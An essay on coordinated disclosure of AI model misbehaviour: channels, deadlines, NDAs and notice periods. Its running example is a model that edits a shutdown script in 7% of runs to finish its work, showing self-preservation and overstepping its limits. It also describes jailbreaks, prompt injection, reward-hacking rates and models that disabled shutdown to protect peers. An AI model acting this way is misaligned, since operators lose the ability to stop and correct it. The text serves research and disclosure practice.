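# Notifying AI developers before publishing findings of model misbehaviour

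## What researchers disclose, and where the habit of giving notice comes from

Researchers outside AI companies test the companies' models by buying ordinary access, setting tasks and recording what the model does. Some of their published findings concern misbehaviour, such as a model deceiving its user, cheating on a task or resisting shutdown. Many of these researchers tell the model's developer before they publish. The custom comes from computer security, where people who find a security flaw in a program usually report it privately first. No general rule requires people who study a model's behaviour to do the same.

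Suppose three researchers run a publicly available model through 200 routine office tasks on a test computer. Partway through each task, a message says that the machine will shut down in five minutes. In 14 of the runs, the model edits the shutdown script so that it can finish its work. Nobody told it to protect itself or tried to trick it. The researchers have a draft paper, which they can post tomorrow or hold until they have written to the developer, though few developers have an address for this kind of report. If they write first, they have to decide whether to wait for an answer before posting, and for how long. Other developers' models may do the same thing, so the researchers may have more than one company to tell.

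### Four kinds of finding

The group has a propensity finding, which is evidence of what a model tends to do when nobody attacks it. Such a finding is a rate under stated conditions. Here the rate is 7% of runs with that message, script and model version, and rewording the message might halve or double it.

A capability finding is evidence of what a model can do when someone asks or pushes it to. Suppose the researchers order the same model to keep the machine running at any cost, and it disables the script in 190 runs out of 200. That result shows that the model can disable the script, which the 14 unprompted runs already prove. It reveals little about what the model does when left alone, because a model that never disables the script unasked could produce the same result.

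A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to break a system's security. For example, if an AI assistant passes text from web pages to a program that executes it, a stranger who controls a page can run commands on the user's computer. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps people who find vulnerabilities and software makers deal with each other, defines the term broadly. Its *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes vulnerabilities as "conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The CVE programme, which keeps the standard public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, has a narrower definition, reproduced in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024). It requires an exploitable weakness that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a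 component. The shutdown result would probably not meet the CVE definition, since nobody exploited anything. It might meet CERT/CC's if the operator's power to switch the machine off counts as part of an implicit security policy.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. For example, a model might refuse a plain request for a nerve-agent recipe but provide the recipe when the user puts the request in a scene from a play. A jailbreak resembles a vulnerability in that a person has to use it, and anyone who reads the exact wording can copy it.

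One experiment can produce more than one kind of finding. If the model in the example had stopped the shutdown through an unknown vulnerability in the operating system, the researchers would have found both a propensity in the model and a vulnerability in somebody else's product. They could report the vulnerability to the operating system's maker, as is customary in security, but would still have to decide what to do about the propensity.

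### How coordinated vulnerability disclosure works

The custom in computer security is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports a weakness privately and publication follows after a fix or a deadline. People used to call it "responsible disclosure". OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* explains that the name changed because at least two parties, each with their own wants, have to work together. CERT/CC has coordinated such cases since 1988, according to its guide, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*.

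The process starts with a private report to the vendor, the firm or project that makes the product. The report is private because a public warning can help attackers until the flaw is fixed if it doesn't give users a way to respond. CERT/CC describes the process as a way to reduce the adversary's advantage while someone works on a remedy.

The vendor then acknowledges the report. Without a reply, the finder cannot tell whether the repair is slow or the email was lost. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner agencies advised vendors to answer within two to three business days and to keep such reports out of ordinary customer support, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). Shortly before, Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at the security firm GitGuardian,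 had found CISA's internal cloud keys in a public code repository. Nine emails about it went unanswered, and CISA learned of the problem when a journalist asked about it.

Next, the vendor checks that the report is accurate, ranks it against other work, and builds and tests a patch. The reporter may then check the patch for flaws. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, has seen first patches that were incomplete or opened a new hole.

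Researchers set a deadline for publication because a vendor with unlimited time may delay the fix indefinitely. Before Project Zero existed, its researchers let vendors set the publication date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Meanwhile, attackers were finding or buying many of the same bugs, so the users the secrecy was meant to protect stayed exposed. The record under deadlines looks much better. Project Zero counted 1,927 new or fixed reports between February 2015, when it began to allow a 14-day grace period, and July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them (about 85%) within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period, and the other 60 became public without a patch. These are the team's own figures, and there is no comparison group of vendors without a deadline. Project Zero also concedes that some vendors have moved its reports ahead of other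 people's, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for finders who set no deadline.

The last step is the advisory, a public notice that describes the problem and how users can get the patch or protect themselves without one. Users need it because a patch works only once someone installs it. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* aims for the agency, vendor and reporter to publish at the same time, so that the people who run the affected systems get clear instructions in time to act on them.

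A finder can handle all this alone or ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to help when the vendor does not answer, when the two sides disagree, or when one weakness affects many products. CERT/CC may decline a valid report for lack of time or because the problem is minor. If it takes the case, it tries to reach the vendor and sets an embargo, a period in which the parties agree not to publish. It also helps develop and test the patch if necessary, and notifies other vendors whose products contain the same component. One to two weeks before publication, it typically sends the draft advisory to the vendor and the reporter for comments. Submitting a report gives CERT/CC the final decision over what appears on its own site, but the finder still owns the information and may publish it at any time.

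CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows vendors to comment on an advisory but not to block it. The centre asks vendors for statements and posts them even when they contradict its own assessment.

### The standard deadlines

CERT/CC discloses a vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC (2000) announced this rule in October, and the current policy repeats it almost word for word, although the centre's description of its procedure counts the 45 days from the first attempt to contact the vendor. CERT/CC can publish earlier if the vulnerability is being actively exploited or the threat is especially serious, and later if the problem requires a change to an established standard. CISA may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to reach a vendor, if the vendor does not respond or will not agree to a reasonable timetable.

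Until 13 November 2026, Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gave vendors 90 days to produce a patch. If they met that deadline, the team withheld the details for another 30 days while users installed it. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) replaced this with a single deadline, counted from the day of the report, after which the details become public whether or not the bug is fixed. The deadline is now 90 days and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Exceptions remain for bugs that attackers are already exploiting, for details that others have published and for vendors who ask for earlier release. The team will also still make rare exceptions for hardware.

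Her reasons concern speed and workload. Language models help attackers find bugs, so an attacker is more likely to already know about a bug when it is reported. They also help attackers use a patch to identify the bug it fixes almost at once, so the extra 30 days no longer hid anything. With the same tools, Project Zero now finds several bugs a week in products where it once found a few a year. Negotiating with vendors over whether each bug was fixed, or whether the grace period applied, was becoming unmanageable, and a single fixed number of days lets both sides automate the process. The gradual schedule was a concession to vendors, who warned that a sudden cut would expose users to unfixed bugs and might lead some firms to stop trying to meet the deadline.

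Three days later, the AI developer Anthropic took a similar approach. According to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the company will cut its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity bugs and to 45 for the rest, for reports made from 1 January 2027. The change covers weaknesses that Anthropic reports to other vendors and maintainers. It sets no timetable for outsiders who find something out about Claude, the company's own model. Anthropic is unusually explicit about the assumptions behind the old window, which were that fixes moved at human speed and that a second person was unlikely to find the same bug soon.

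CERT/CC's published reason for not choosing a 30-day limit is that 45 days is already hard for a large organisation and a shorter limit would not realistically help. That argument is about how long a vendor needs, while Silvanovich's is about how long an attacker needs. If AI tools have shortened both times, as Anthropic believes, a 30-day limit is easier to defend than it was when CERT/CC chose 45. None of these limits came from studying how long a developer needs to respond to a report that its model resists shutdown.

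### What the practice assumes

One assumption behind the security custom is that some attacker does not yet know about the weakness and would use it to do harm. The delay protects against such attackers, which is why organisations shorten it once exploitation has begun, to seven days in Anthropic's case. Even in software, the protection can be smaller than it seems. Project Zero argues that publishing a small number of unfixed bugs barely helps attackers in the short term, because those with the skills to turn a typical report into a working attack could have found another bug anyway.

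It also assumes that a vendor can make a patch. When a vendor tells Project Zero that it will not fix a reported bug, for example, the team publishes the technical details and stops treating the report as a vulnerability, so anyone may discuss it like an ordinary bug.

Machine learning has already produced a case with no obvious vendor to notify. CERT/CC once issued a note on a weakness shared by all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. An attacker can alter an input so that such a classifier mislabels it. The inventors of gradient descent had deployed nothing, and CERT/CC had no easy way to tell which products contained such a classifier. It concluded that coordination built around vendors may not suit at least some problems in AI.

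Finally, the practice assumes a defect that the vendor can confirm. A good report includes a demonstration, such as a file that crashes the program in a particular way. Cattell and colleagues argue that machine-learning models often lack a clear line between the exploited and unexploited states, and that a problem with a model has to meet a statistical threshold to count as a problem. Their example is a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is of little use, and even thousands may require only new training data. A report that describes an easy way to get any message past the filter is valuable. Some errors, though, are so unacceptable to the developer that a single instance is enough to count as a problem.

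The contrast with ordinary software is easy to overstate. Silvanovich writes that it has always been difficult to decide whether a bug counts as fixed, especially in code that runs on the vendor's own servers, and that the decision often took several rounds of correspondence. Project Zero will still track fixes, but the publication date no longer depends on whether the bug counts as fixed.

### From vulnerability to flaw

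In 2024, Sven Cattell of AI Village, an AI security group, and Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, proposed keeping the procedure but extending it beyond security vulnerabilities. They observed that many important reports about AI systems concern bias or untrustworthy output, which may not fit the accepted definition of a vulnerability. Even reports closer to security were treated inconsistently. CERT issued a note about a bypass of the Cylance malware detector, but the bypass received no CVE number, while a method of copying Proofpoint's email filter did receive one.

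They therefore introduced the term "flaw" for any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope its makers defined. Intent means the model's stated purpose and intended uses. Scope means what the model should and should not do, and its known limitations. The definition does not require an attacker or harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability.

Coordinated flaw disclosure, as Cattell and colleagues named their scheme, needs a written standard for judging reports. They would therefore add a detailed statement of intent and scope to model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model. Because people use models in ways the developer never listed, the scheme includes a way to add common unforeseen uses to the scope. An automated process would help reproduce reported problems, and an independent panel would settle disputes. The panel is meant to address problems they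 describe on both sides. A submitter can make ordinary error look damning, and a vendor can dismiss a valid report by claiming, on statistical grounds that no outsider can check, that the system is working within its parameters. In 2024 the scheme was still a proposal and had yet to be piloted.

The three researchers with the shutdown result have a much better claim under this definition than under the CVE wording. If the developer states in its model card that the model stops when its operator orders it to, then 14 edited scripts in 200 runs are behaviour outside the stated intent. If the developer doesn't mention shutdown in the card, the claim is weaker, because the developer's own description sets the standard. A developer that has already published a similar rate from its own tests could also dispute the word "unexpected", replying that it expected the behaviour and had listed it among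 the model's known limitations. The panel would then have to decide whether a listed tendency can still count as a flaw.

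## Where a finding about behaviour can be sent

The three researchers with the shutdown result would probably start with the developer's vulnerability disclosure policy, a page that explains which reports the company accepts and how to send them. Most companies wrote these pages for people who find security flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), the largest study of these policies, examined 264 companies that sell AI products.

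### What AI vendors' policies cover

Piao and colleagues sampled companies from product lists published by Gartner, a market research firm, in nine AI-related categories, including model providers, coding assistants and data-science platforms. For each company, they looked for a policy in security.txt files (standard files in which websites list their security contacts), on three platforms that host reporting programmes, and through web searches. They then checked the company's own site.

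A search of 264 companies found reporting policies at 168 of them. Of all the companies, 40% ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for valid reports, about 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 21 companies gave only a contact address. The other 96 companies, or 36%, had no reporting channel, not even a security email address. The search may have missed some, but a researcher who looked in the same places would miss them too.

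Using keyword searches and a manual review, the team then found that 48 of the 264 companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. They divided the relevant passages into 422 units. Two authors separately coded a random 100 of these against a shared list of themes and mostly agreed (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.82). The first author coded the rest. The table gives some of the counts for these 48 policies only.

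| Type of issue | Times in scope | Times out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Copying the model (extraction) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions in text the model reads) | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

In some places, Piao and colleagues also give 42% for harmful output and 17% for hallucination, but the shares above follow from their counts. Those counts are so small that the share for hallucination would roughly double if one more company accepted reports of it.

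Companies accept reports about AI systems most readily when the problem breaks a familiar security goal, such as keeping one customer's data from another. They are much less willing to accept reports about what a model writes or does. Eight vendors justified exclusions by citing a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven regarded the behaviour as expected. Five said that testers cannot reproduce some problems reliably, and two, including OpenAI, said that they cannot fix some problems directly.

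All of these objections could be raised against the shutdown result. The most obvious difficulty is reproducibility, because the model edited the script in only 7% of runs. An employee of the developer who repeated the task in ten independent runs would have a 48% chance of seeing no edit (0.93¹⁰), and might then close an accurate report as unreproducible.

Piao and colleagues sorted the 264 companies into three profiles:

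- Proactive companies (46, or 17%) address AI reports in their policies. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, explain in some detail what they want. Another 29 simply add AI products or types of attack to a list, and eight, including OpenAI at the time, sent AI issues to a separate address and paid nothing for them.
- Silent companies (115, or 44%) have a channel but do not mention AI in their policies. They may still act on reports. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has fixed a prompt-injection flaw although its policy does not refer to AI.
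- Restrictive companies (103, or 39%) are mostly the 96 with no channel. Only seven have a policy that rejects AI reports outright.

Companies that make the underlying models do better than the rest. About 48% of them mention AI vulnerabilities or products in their policies, and only 8% have no reporting channel. Researchers who study a well-known model will therefore usually find somewhere to send a report, but the company may well not accept their kind of report.

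The study cannot show how many companies would accept a propensity finding. Its coding scheme has no category for deception, resistance to shutdown or cheating on tasks. Harmful output is probably the nearest category, but it includes text a user deliberately asked for. A few relevant clauses might also be among the seven mentions coded as "others". The researchers read policies but did not send test reports, and they could not see the scope of ten private programmes. Their data collection ended in August 2025.

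### What five large developers accept

In the policy that Piao and colleagues collected, OpenAI argued that problems with a model do not suit a bug bounty because they are not standalone flaws. But it now runs a second bounty, the *Safety Bug Bounty*, through which it accepts issues that pose "meaningful abuse and safety risks" even if they are not security vulnerabilities. The first scenarios it lists involve agents (AI systems that take actions for a user) and attacks on them. OpenAI decides on other flaws case by case, and the researcher has to identify a direct path to user harm and discrete steps to remedy it, according to the terms quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*.

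The shutdown result might qualify under that clause, or as a design problem that could lead to material harm, which SecurityWeek lists as within scope. Neither route is promising, because an edited script on a test computer harmed nobody and the remedy may be to retrain the model. OpenAI also expects an attack on an agent to work about half the time, according to *OpenAI Launches Safety Bug Bounty to Catch AI Abuse*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. If the company applied the same standard to unprompted behaviour, a rate of 7% would be far too low.

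OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams read the submissions, which arrive through the platform Bugcrowd. The programme follows the rules of the company's security bounty, with some additions. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems. It found that OpenAI's Bugcrowd form, as of September 2025, came with a route to public disclosure, but it found no such route for the form ordinary users fill in to report content that breaks OpenAI's rules.

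Anthropic gives the clearest invitation of the five. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes adversarial testing of its models and problems with their output from the security channel, but the company welcomes reports of "safety issues, 'jailbreaks,' and similar concerns" at its usersafety mailbox. A model that edits a shutdown script is a safety issue in any ordinary sense of the term. The company asks for enough detail to replicate the problem and does not require secrecy.

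It is less clear who at Anthropic would read the report. An undated version of Anthropic's policy on HackerOne, another bounty platform, directs the same kind of report to a different mailbox, modelbugbounty. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes usersafety as a service for users and lists "open channels" with the research community separately. An older help page, *Reporting Harmful or Illegal Content*, says the Trust and Safety team receives complaints that users make with the thumbs-down button.

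Anthropic's more specialised routes would not help the three researchers. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires an application and covers only jailbreaks of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) is for universal jailbreaks (techniques that work across many harmful requests) that elicit information about biological threats.

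The other three developers, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), all exclude jailbreaks and problems with model content from their vulnerability programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026). Their paper, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, is the best recent account of these developers. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models.

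Google's reason is that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It prefers people to use the feedback tools inside its products, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of them. One is a thumbs-down button with a choice of labels, including "Took a harmful action", which describes the edited shutdown script well. But the feedback attaches to a single response, so users cannot properly report that the model did this in 14 of 200 runs. They also receive no acknowledgement and cannot track what happens next. The other tool is for reporting unlawful content, and Google warns that it may not act on these reports.

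Google accepts some reports about AI through its reward programme. Longpre and colleagues found that three of the programme's four categories of prompt attack were in scope and had a route to public disclosure. Piao and colleagues describe a separate Google programme for abuse. Both programmes are designed for cases in which someone attacks or misuses a product, but the shutdown result involves no such person.

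Piao and colleagues counted Meta among the nine companies that actively support AI reports, and Meta has its own rules for calculating payments for them. But according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it excludes content problems, and Piao and colleagues quote it as rejecting issues that people cannot consistently reproduce. Neither account gives another Meta address for behavioural findings or describes any secrecy terms that would apply to them.

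SpaceXAI says that "model issues are out of scope" for its bounty and directs researchers to a safety mailbox instead. "Model issues" is broad enough to include a propensity finding, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention no secrecy terms for the mailbox. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots of several harmful responses, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. One email is weak evidence of how the company handles reports, but a report about edited shutdown scripts seems unlikely to get faster attention.

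Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits, as well as understaffing, may explain why a report goes unanswered. Legal scholars have warned that a developer may avoid documenting the risks of its models because plaintiffs could use the record to prove negligence. Leaving a report unanswered creates less of a record than corresponding about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no evidence that this explains any particular case.

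### Secrecy in bounty programmes

OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But to take part, a researcher must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal specified information. The company then grades each submission against a rubric that the researcher cannot see.

The agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote are broad. OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, including those it has already fixed, outside the programme without its express consent. These terms have no end date, whereas secrecy in coordinated vulnerability disclosure usually ends with a fix or a deadline. They also leave unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies'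 models may warn the other companies.

Dangerous findings can evidently be handled without this kind of secrecy. Anthropic recently opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5, one of its models, to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit without an NDA, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for the reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the openness to outside pressure, since the US government had reportedly forced a suspension of access to the model within days of its launch because of its cyber capabilities.

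They also argue that researchers outside the bounty programmes have nowhere safe to send a jailbreak involving weapons of mass destruction. This seems too strong for Anthropic, which posted a public form for biological jailbreaks in March 2026. Their point about reliable handling still stands, because a form helps only if someone acts on the reports.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write about jailbreaks throughout, so applying their argument to propensity findings takes a further step. The three researchers would gain little from joining a weapons bounty, because their finding is outside its scope. They can send it to a general mailbox without signing anything and remain free to publish. The agreements matter more to someone who has already joined. Suppose a participant is testing a jailbreak and notices that the model lies about which files it has deleted. OpenAI's wording would plausibly cover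 that observation too, since it came from a prompt and a completion inside the programme. The participant might have to reproduce the behaviour through ordinary access before publishing it, and even then the company could dispute where the finding came from. Contracts for privileged access raise similar problems.

A narrow channel can also leave researchers with less legal protection. Many disclosure policies contain a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI and in 18% of the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that testers who probe for harmful output breach the developers' usage rules, and that a safe harbour may not protect them if the policy excludes jailbreaks. The three researchers run a smaller risk because they gave the model routine office tasks, but if the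 policy excludes behavioural findings, they cannot be sure that the safe harbour covers them either.

### One form for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues propose a single reporting tool, FLARE-AI, to deal with the scattered channels. They designed it after comparing the 12 existing systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A reporter fills in one form, and the tool produces a standardised report that can go to several developers, coordinators and public databases of AI incidents.

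The form accepts propensity findings. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw in almost the same words CERT/CC uses to define a vulnerability, but extend the definition from security policies to policies on safety and "other undesirable effects". They cover all flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents, whether or not anyone acted maliciously or was harmed.

The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The three researchers would probably answer no to each. Their finding would then count as a hazard, which the tool's designers define as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The researchers could describe how common the behaviour is, explain how to reproduce it and attach statistical evidence, which suits a result expressed as a rate. The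 list of flaw types fits less well because it draws on lists of AI risks by OWASP, a security non-profit.

Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that users of the tool can have their report sent to the university's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, as well as to government agencies, databases and developers. The tool automatically suggests CERT/CC for security vulnerabilities and incident databases for harm that has already happened. A hazard with no attacker and no victim fits neither category, but the researchers could still select CERT/CC themselves, and its staff would decide whether to take the case.

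For now the tool is a demonstration. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, announced on 1 July that it delivers reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. To report to anyone else, users can download the finished report and email it. Nobody has yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or better replies.

Even so, the FLARE-AI form already addresses one gap in the older systems. Organisations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether the reporter has published the finding, or is about to, so they can set priorities. Only CERT/CC and Google asked for this on their forms. Reporters using FLARE-AI are asked whether they intend to publish and roughly when, which is the main thing a researcher giving notice has to tell the developer.

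### The advantage of knowing someone

Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know about the existing reporting channels, particularly those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Even those who did could be confused, because developers often keep two or three addresses for different kinds of report. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a researcher reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations might spend a day or more filling in forms.

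Researchers can report a finding through personal contacts at the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that developers often provide no clear way to get a jailbreak to the right team, so they had to write to people they knew on those teams. Gleave was well placed to do this because FAR.AI tests models before release for many of the large developers. Most researchers have no such contacts. Developers listened to Gleave, but they disputed how serious the findings were, set their own timetables for fixes and did not guarantee that they would act.

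Personal contacts at the developer probably matter more for a propensity finding than for a jailbreak. An employee can often check a jailbreak by pasting in a prompt and reading the answer. To check the shutdown result, someone has to rebuild the test computer, run the task perhaps 200 times and judge whether 14 edits reveal anything about the model. The staff who sort a general safety mailbox may lack the time or expertise for that, and may not know which colleague has both. A researcher who used to work with someone on the developer's alignment team can ask that person who should see the draft.

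A researcher with a contact at the developer may learn before publication that the test script had a bug, or that the developer has seen the same behaviour, and can include the company's answer in the paper. A researcher without one may have only an automated reply, and readers cannot easily tell whether the developer declined to comment or never read the email. Contacts tend to come from former jobs, paid testing and special access to models, so developers may hear earliest from people who have some reason to stay on good terms with them. Neither Barton-Cooper and Gleave nor Longpre and colleagues compared how often developers answer acquaintances and strangers, so it is unknown how much a contact helps in getting a reply.

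## The forms of notice and how long each lasts

Once the three researchers have found an address, they have to decide what to offer the developer. The phrase "shared the findings with the developer" can describe at least five arrangements, including emailing a link on the morning of publication and signing a contract that lets the company block the paper.

| Form | What the developer receives | What it may do | What the researcher gives up | If nobody answers |
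|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at publication | The finished paper, on the day it appears | Reply in public, like anyone else | Nothing | The paper is already out |
| Request for comment | A summary of the finding and a deadline | Send an answer, which the researcher reports | A few days, and some space in the paper | The researcher publishes and notes that no answer came |
| Courtesy draft | The near-final text | Point out errors, though the researcher decides what to change | Usually a week or two | The researcher publishes the text as it stands |
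| Embargo | The finding and usually the evidence, well before the public | Prepare a fix or a response | The freedom to publish before the agreed date | The researcher publishes when the date arrives |
| Approval right | The draft, under a contract | Block or alter the publication | Control over the final text | The contract decides whether silence means consent or refusal |

Researchers often combine these forms. A courtesy draft usually comes with a request for comment, and an embargo can cover the dangerous details of a finding while the rest is already public. For example, *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports flaws in systems that let AI agents make payments. The researchers notified three vendors on 6 July 2026 and set a 90-day embargo on the exact code locations and working exploits. In the meantime, they posted a preprint without those details.

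In the first four arrangements, a developer that never answers cannot delay the paper past the date the researchers chose. If the developer has an approval right, its silence can delay publication past that date, unless the contract treats silence as consent after a fixed number of days. SecureBio, which assesses the biological risks of AI models, refuses to let developers exercise organisational or financial control over its research, and an approval right would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

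Careless wording can make it unclear which form of notice the developer has received. If the three researchers write that they "would welcome your thoughts before we publish", the developer may reasonably expect them to wait for a reply. They can avoid this by naming a publication date and saying they will keep to it whether or not the developer replies.

Some researchers give no notice. *ADVERSA* (2026) got past the safeguards of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and was published without notice to any of these companies because the techniques were already well known. That is a good reason not to wait for a fix but a weaker reason not to send a draft, since a developer might still have found a mistake in the results for its own model.

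### What should set the length

The right notice period depends on what the developer is supposed to do with the time. Checking facts is the quickest task. Once the draft reaches the right person, confirming the model's name, the settings and any quotations takes a few hours. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, gives developers a week with a courtesy draft.

Small factual discrepancies are common enough to make this worthwhile. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that compares models on several measures, including reward hacking (scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend). Its announcement lists the five OpenAI and Anthropic models with the lowest rates, from 0.7% to 9.5%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the lowest rate as 0.8%, for GPT-6.2 Astra,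 which is not one of those five. Someone at OpenAI could probably resolve the discrepancy in minutes.

Reproducing a result takes longer, especially if the behaviour is rare. If a model edits the shutdown script in 7% of runs, its developer needs 42 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one edit. At a rate of 0.5%, it needs 598 runs. One edit shows only that the behaviour exists. To estimate the rate as precisely as the three researchers did, the developer has to match their 200 runs. Even then, 14 edits in 200 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 11%. A second, equally careful experiment could produce 9 edits or 20 without contradicting the first.

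Staff time, including the time it takes to get permission to reply, is likely to be a bigger obstacle than computing. Two weeks seems enough if the researchers send their code and transcripts. If they send only a description, the developer may spend most of that time working out what they did.

Waiting for a fix usually takes longest, and the wait is the hardest to predict. In June 2025, *Whisper Leak* (2025) began notifying 28 providers of a flaw that lets someone watching encrypted traffic infer what a user is discussing with a chatbot. OpenAI and SpaceXAI (then xAI) dealt with it in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to fix it or never replied. The paper was published in November, about five months after notification began. A 90-day limit would have expired before Microsoft finished. If the remedy is retraining, it may have no obvious completion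 date.

A common measure of severity would make it easier to agree on how long a fix should take. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted one for jailbreaks, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. It rates each jailbreak from zero to three on how much capability an attacker gains, how widely it applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then. The scale would be of little use for the shutdown result, which involves no attacker.

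The three researchers could therefore justify giving the developer 7 days to check facts, 14 to replicate the findings or 90 to fix the problem, and they should say which they are offering. A developer that asks for 90 days to check a draft is in effect asking for an embargo.

### The periods on record

Researchers who study model behaviour seldom publish how much notice they gave, and METR's week is one of the few specific figures. For *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of failures in how language models process text, the providers received records of prompts and responses so that they could reproduce the problems, but the account of that process doesn't include how many days' notice they had.

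*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives start dates for the notice period but no end date. The researchers reported a jailbreak that uses coded text to Anthropic in April 2026, and to OpenAI and Google on 20 May. In the paper, dated September, they write that they are "not releasing our findings for now".

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* is the published work closest to the shutdown result. It found that models from at least six developers acted to protect themselves or other models, in some cases by disabling shutdown processes. It is unclear whether any of the six developers received notice beforehand.

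Security researchers are more exact about time limits, and a published limit lets outsiders check whether the researcher kept to it. METR's week is shorter than CERT/CC's 45 days or Project Zero's 90 because those limits allow time to build a patch, whereas METR asks only for corrections. A week may still be too short for researchers the developer doesn't know, because their email could sit in a general mailbox for most of that time.

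### A full preprint without a veto

The best-documented courtesy draft here comes from security research. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people download and open shared model files, some of which can run an attacker's commands on the user's computer. They found six previously unknown vulnerabilities of this kind in Keras and Skops, two tools that offer supposedly safer ways to load a model.

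The team treated the vulnerabilities and the paper separately. They reported each vulnerability under the maintainers' rules, helped to design and test the fixes, and withheld details useful to an attacker until a date agreed with the maintainers. One repair took more than one attempt because the team got around Keras's new list of permitted modules by reusing code that the list allowed.

Digregorio and colleagues also sent the complete preprint privately to Google, Keras, Hugging Face and Skops before circulating it more widely. Much of it concerned problems that could not be patched. They argue that labels such as "safe" mislead people. In their survey, more than 90% of respondents who had shared models but did not work in cybersecurity were unconcerned about malicious code once Keras's safe mode was on. The paper also quotes a private message in which Google's security team concedes that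 a truly safe mode "isn't really possible".

Vendors have good reason to check passages like these, and may also want to soften them. The team discussed the paper with vendors when necessary or on request, but kept "full independence in the research process". This arrangement would suit a propensity finding well, since the developer mainly needs to check the text's claims about its model.

Digregorio and colleagues do not say how many days' notice the vendors had, and they criticise more companies than they list as recipients. Hugging Face uses scanners from Protect AI and JFrog, and the team faults the labels that both give to files they cannot analyse. Protect AI's label reads "No issue". Neither company is listed as a recipient, nor is PyTorch, whose loading settings the survey also covered. Researchers who copy the method should write to every company whose product their finished draft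 criticises.

### When the finding compares companies

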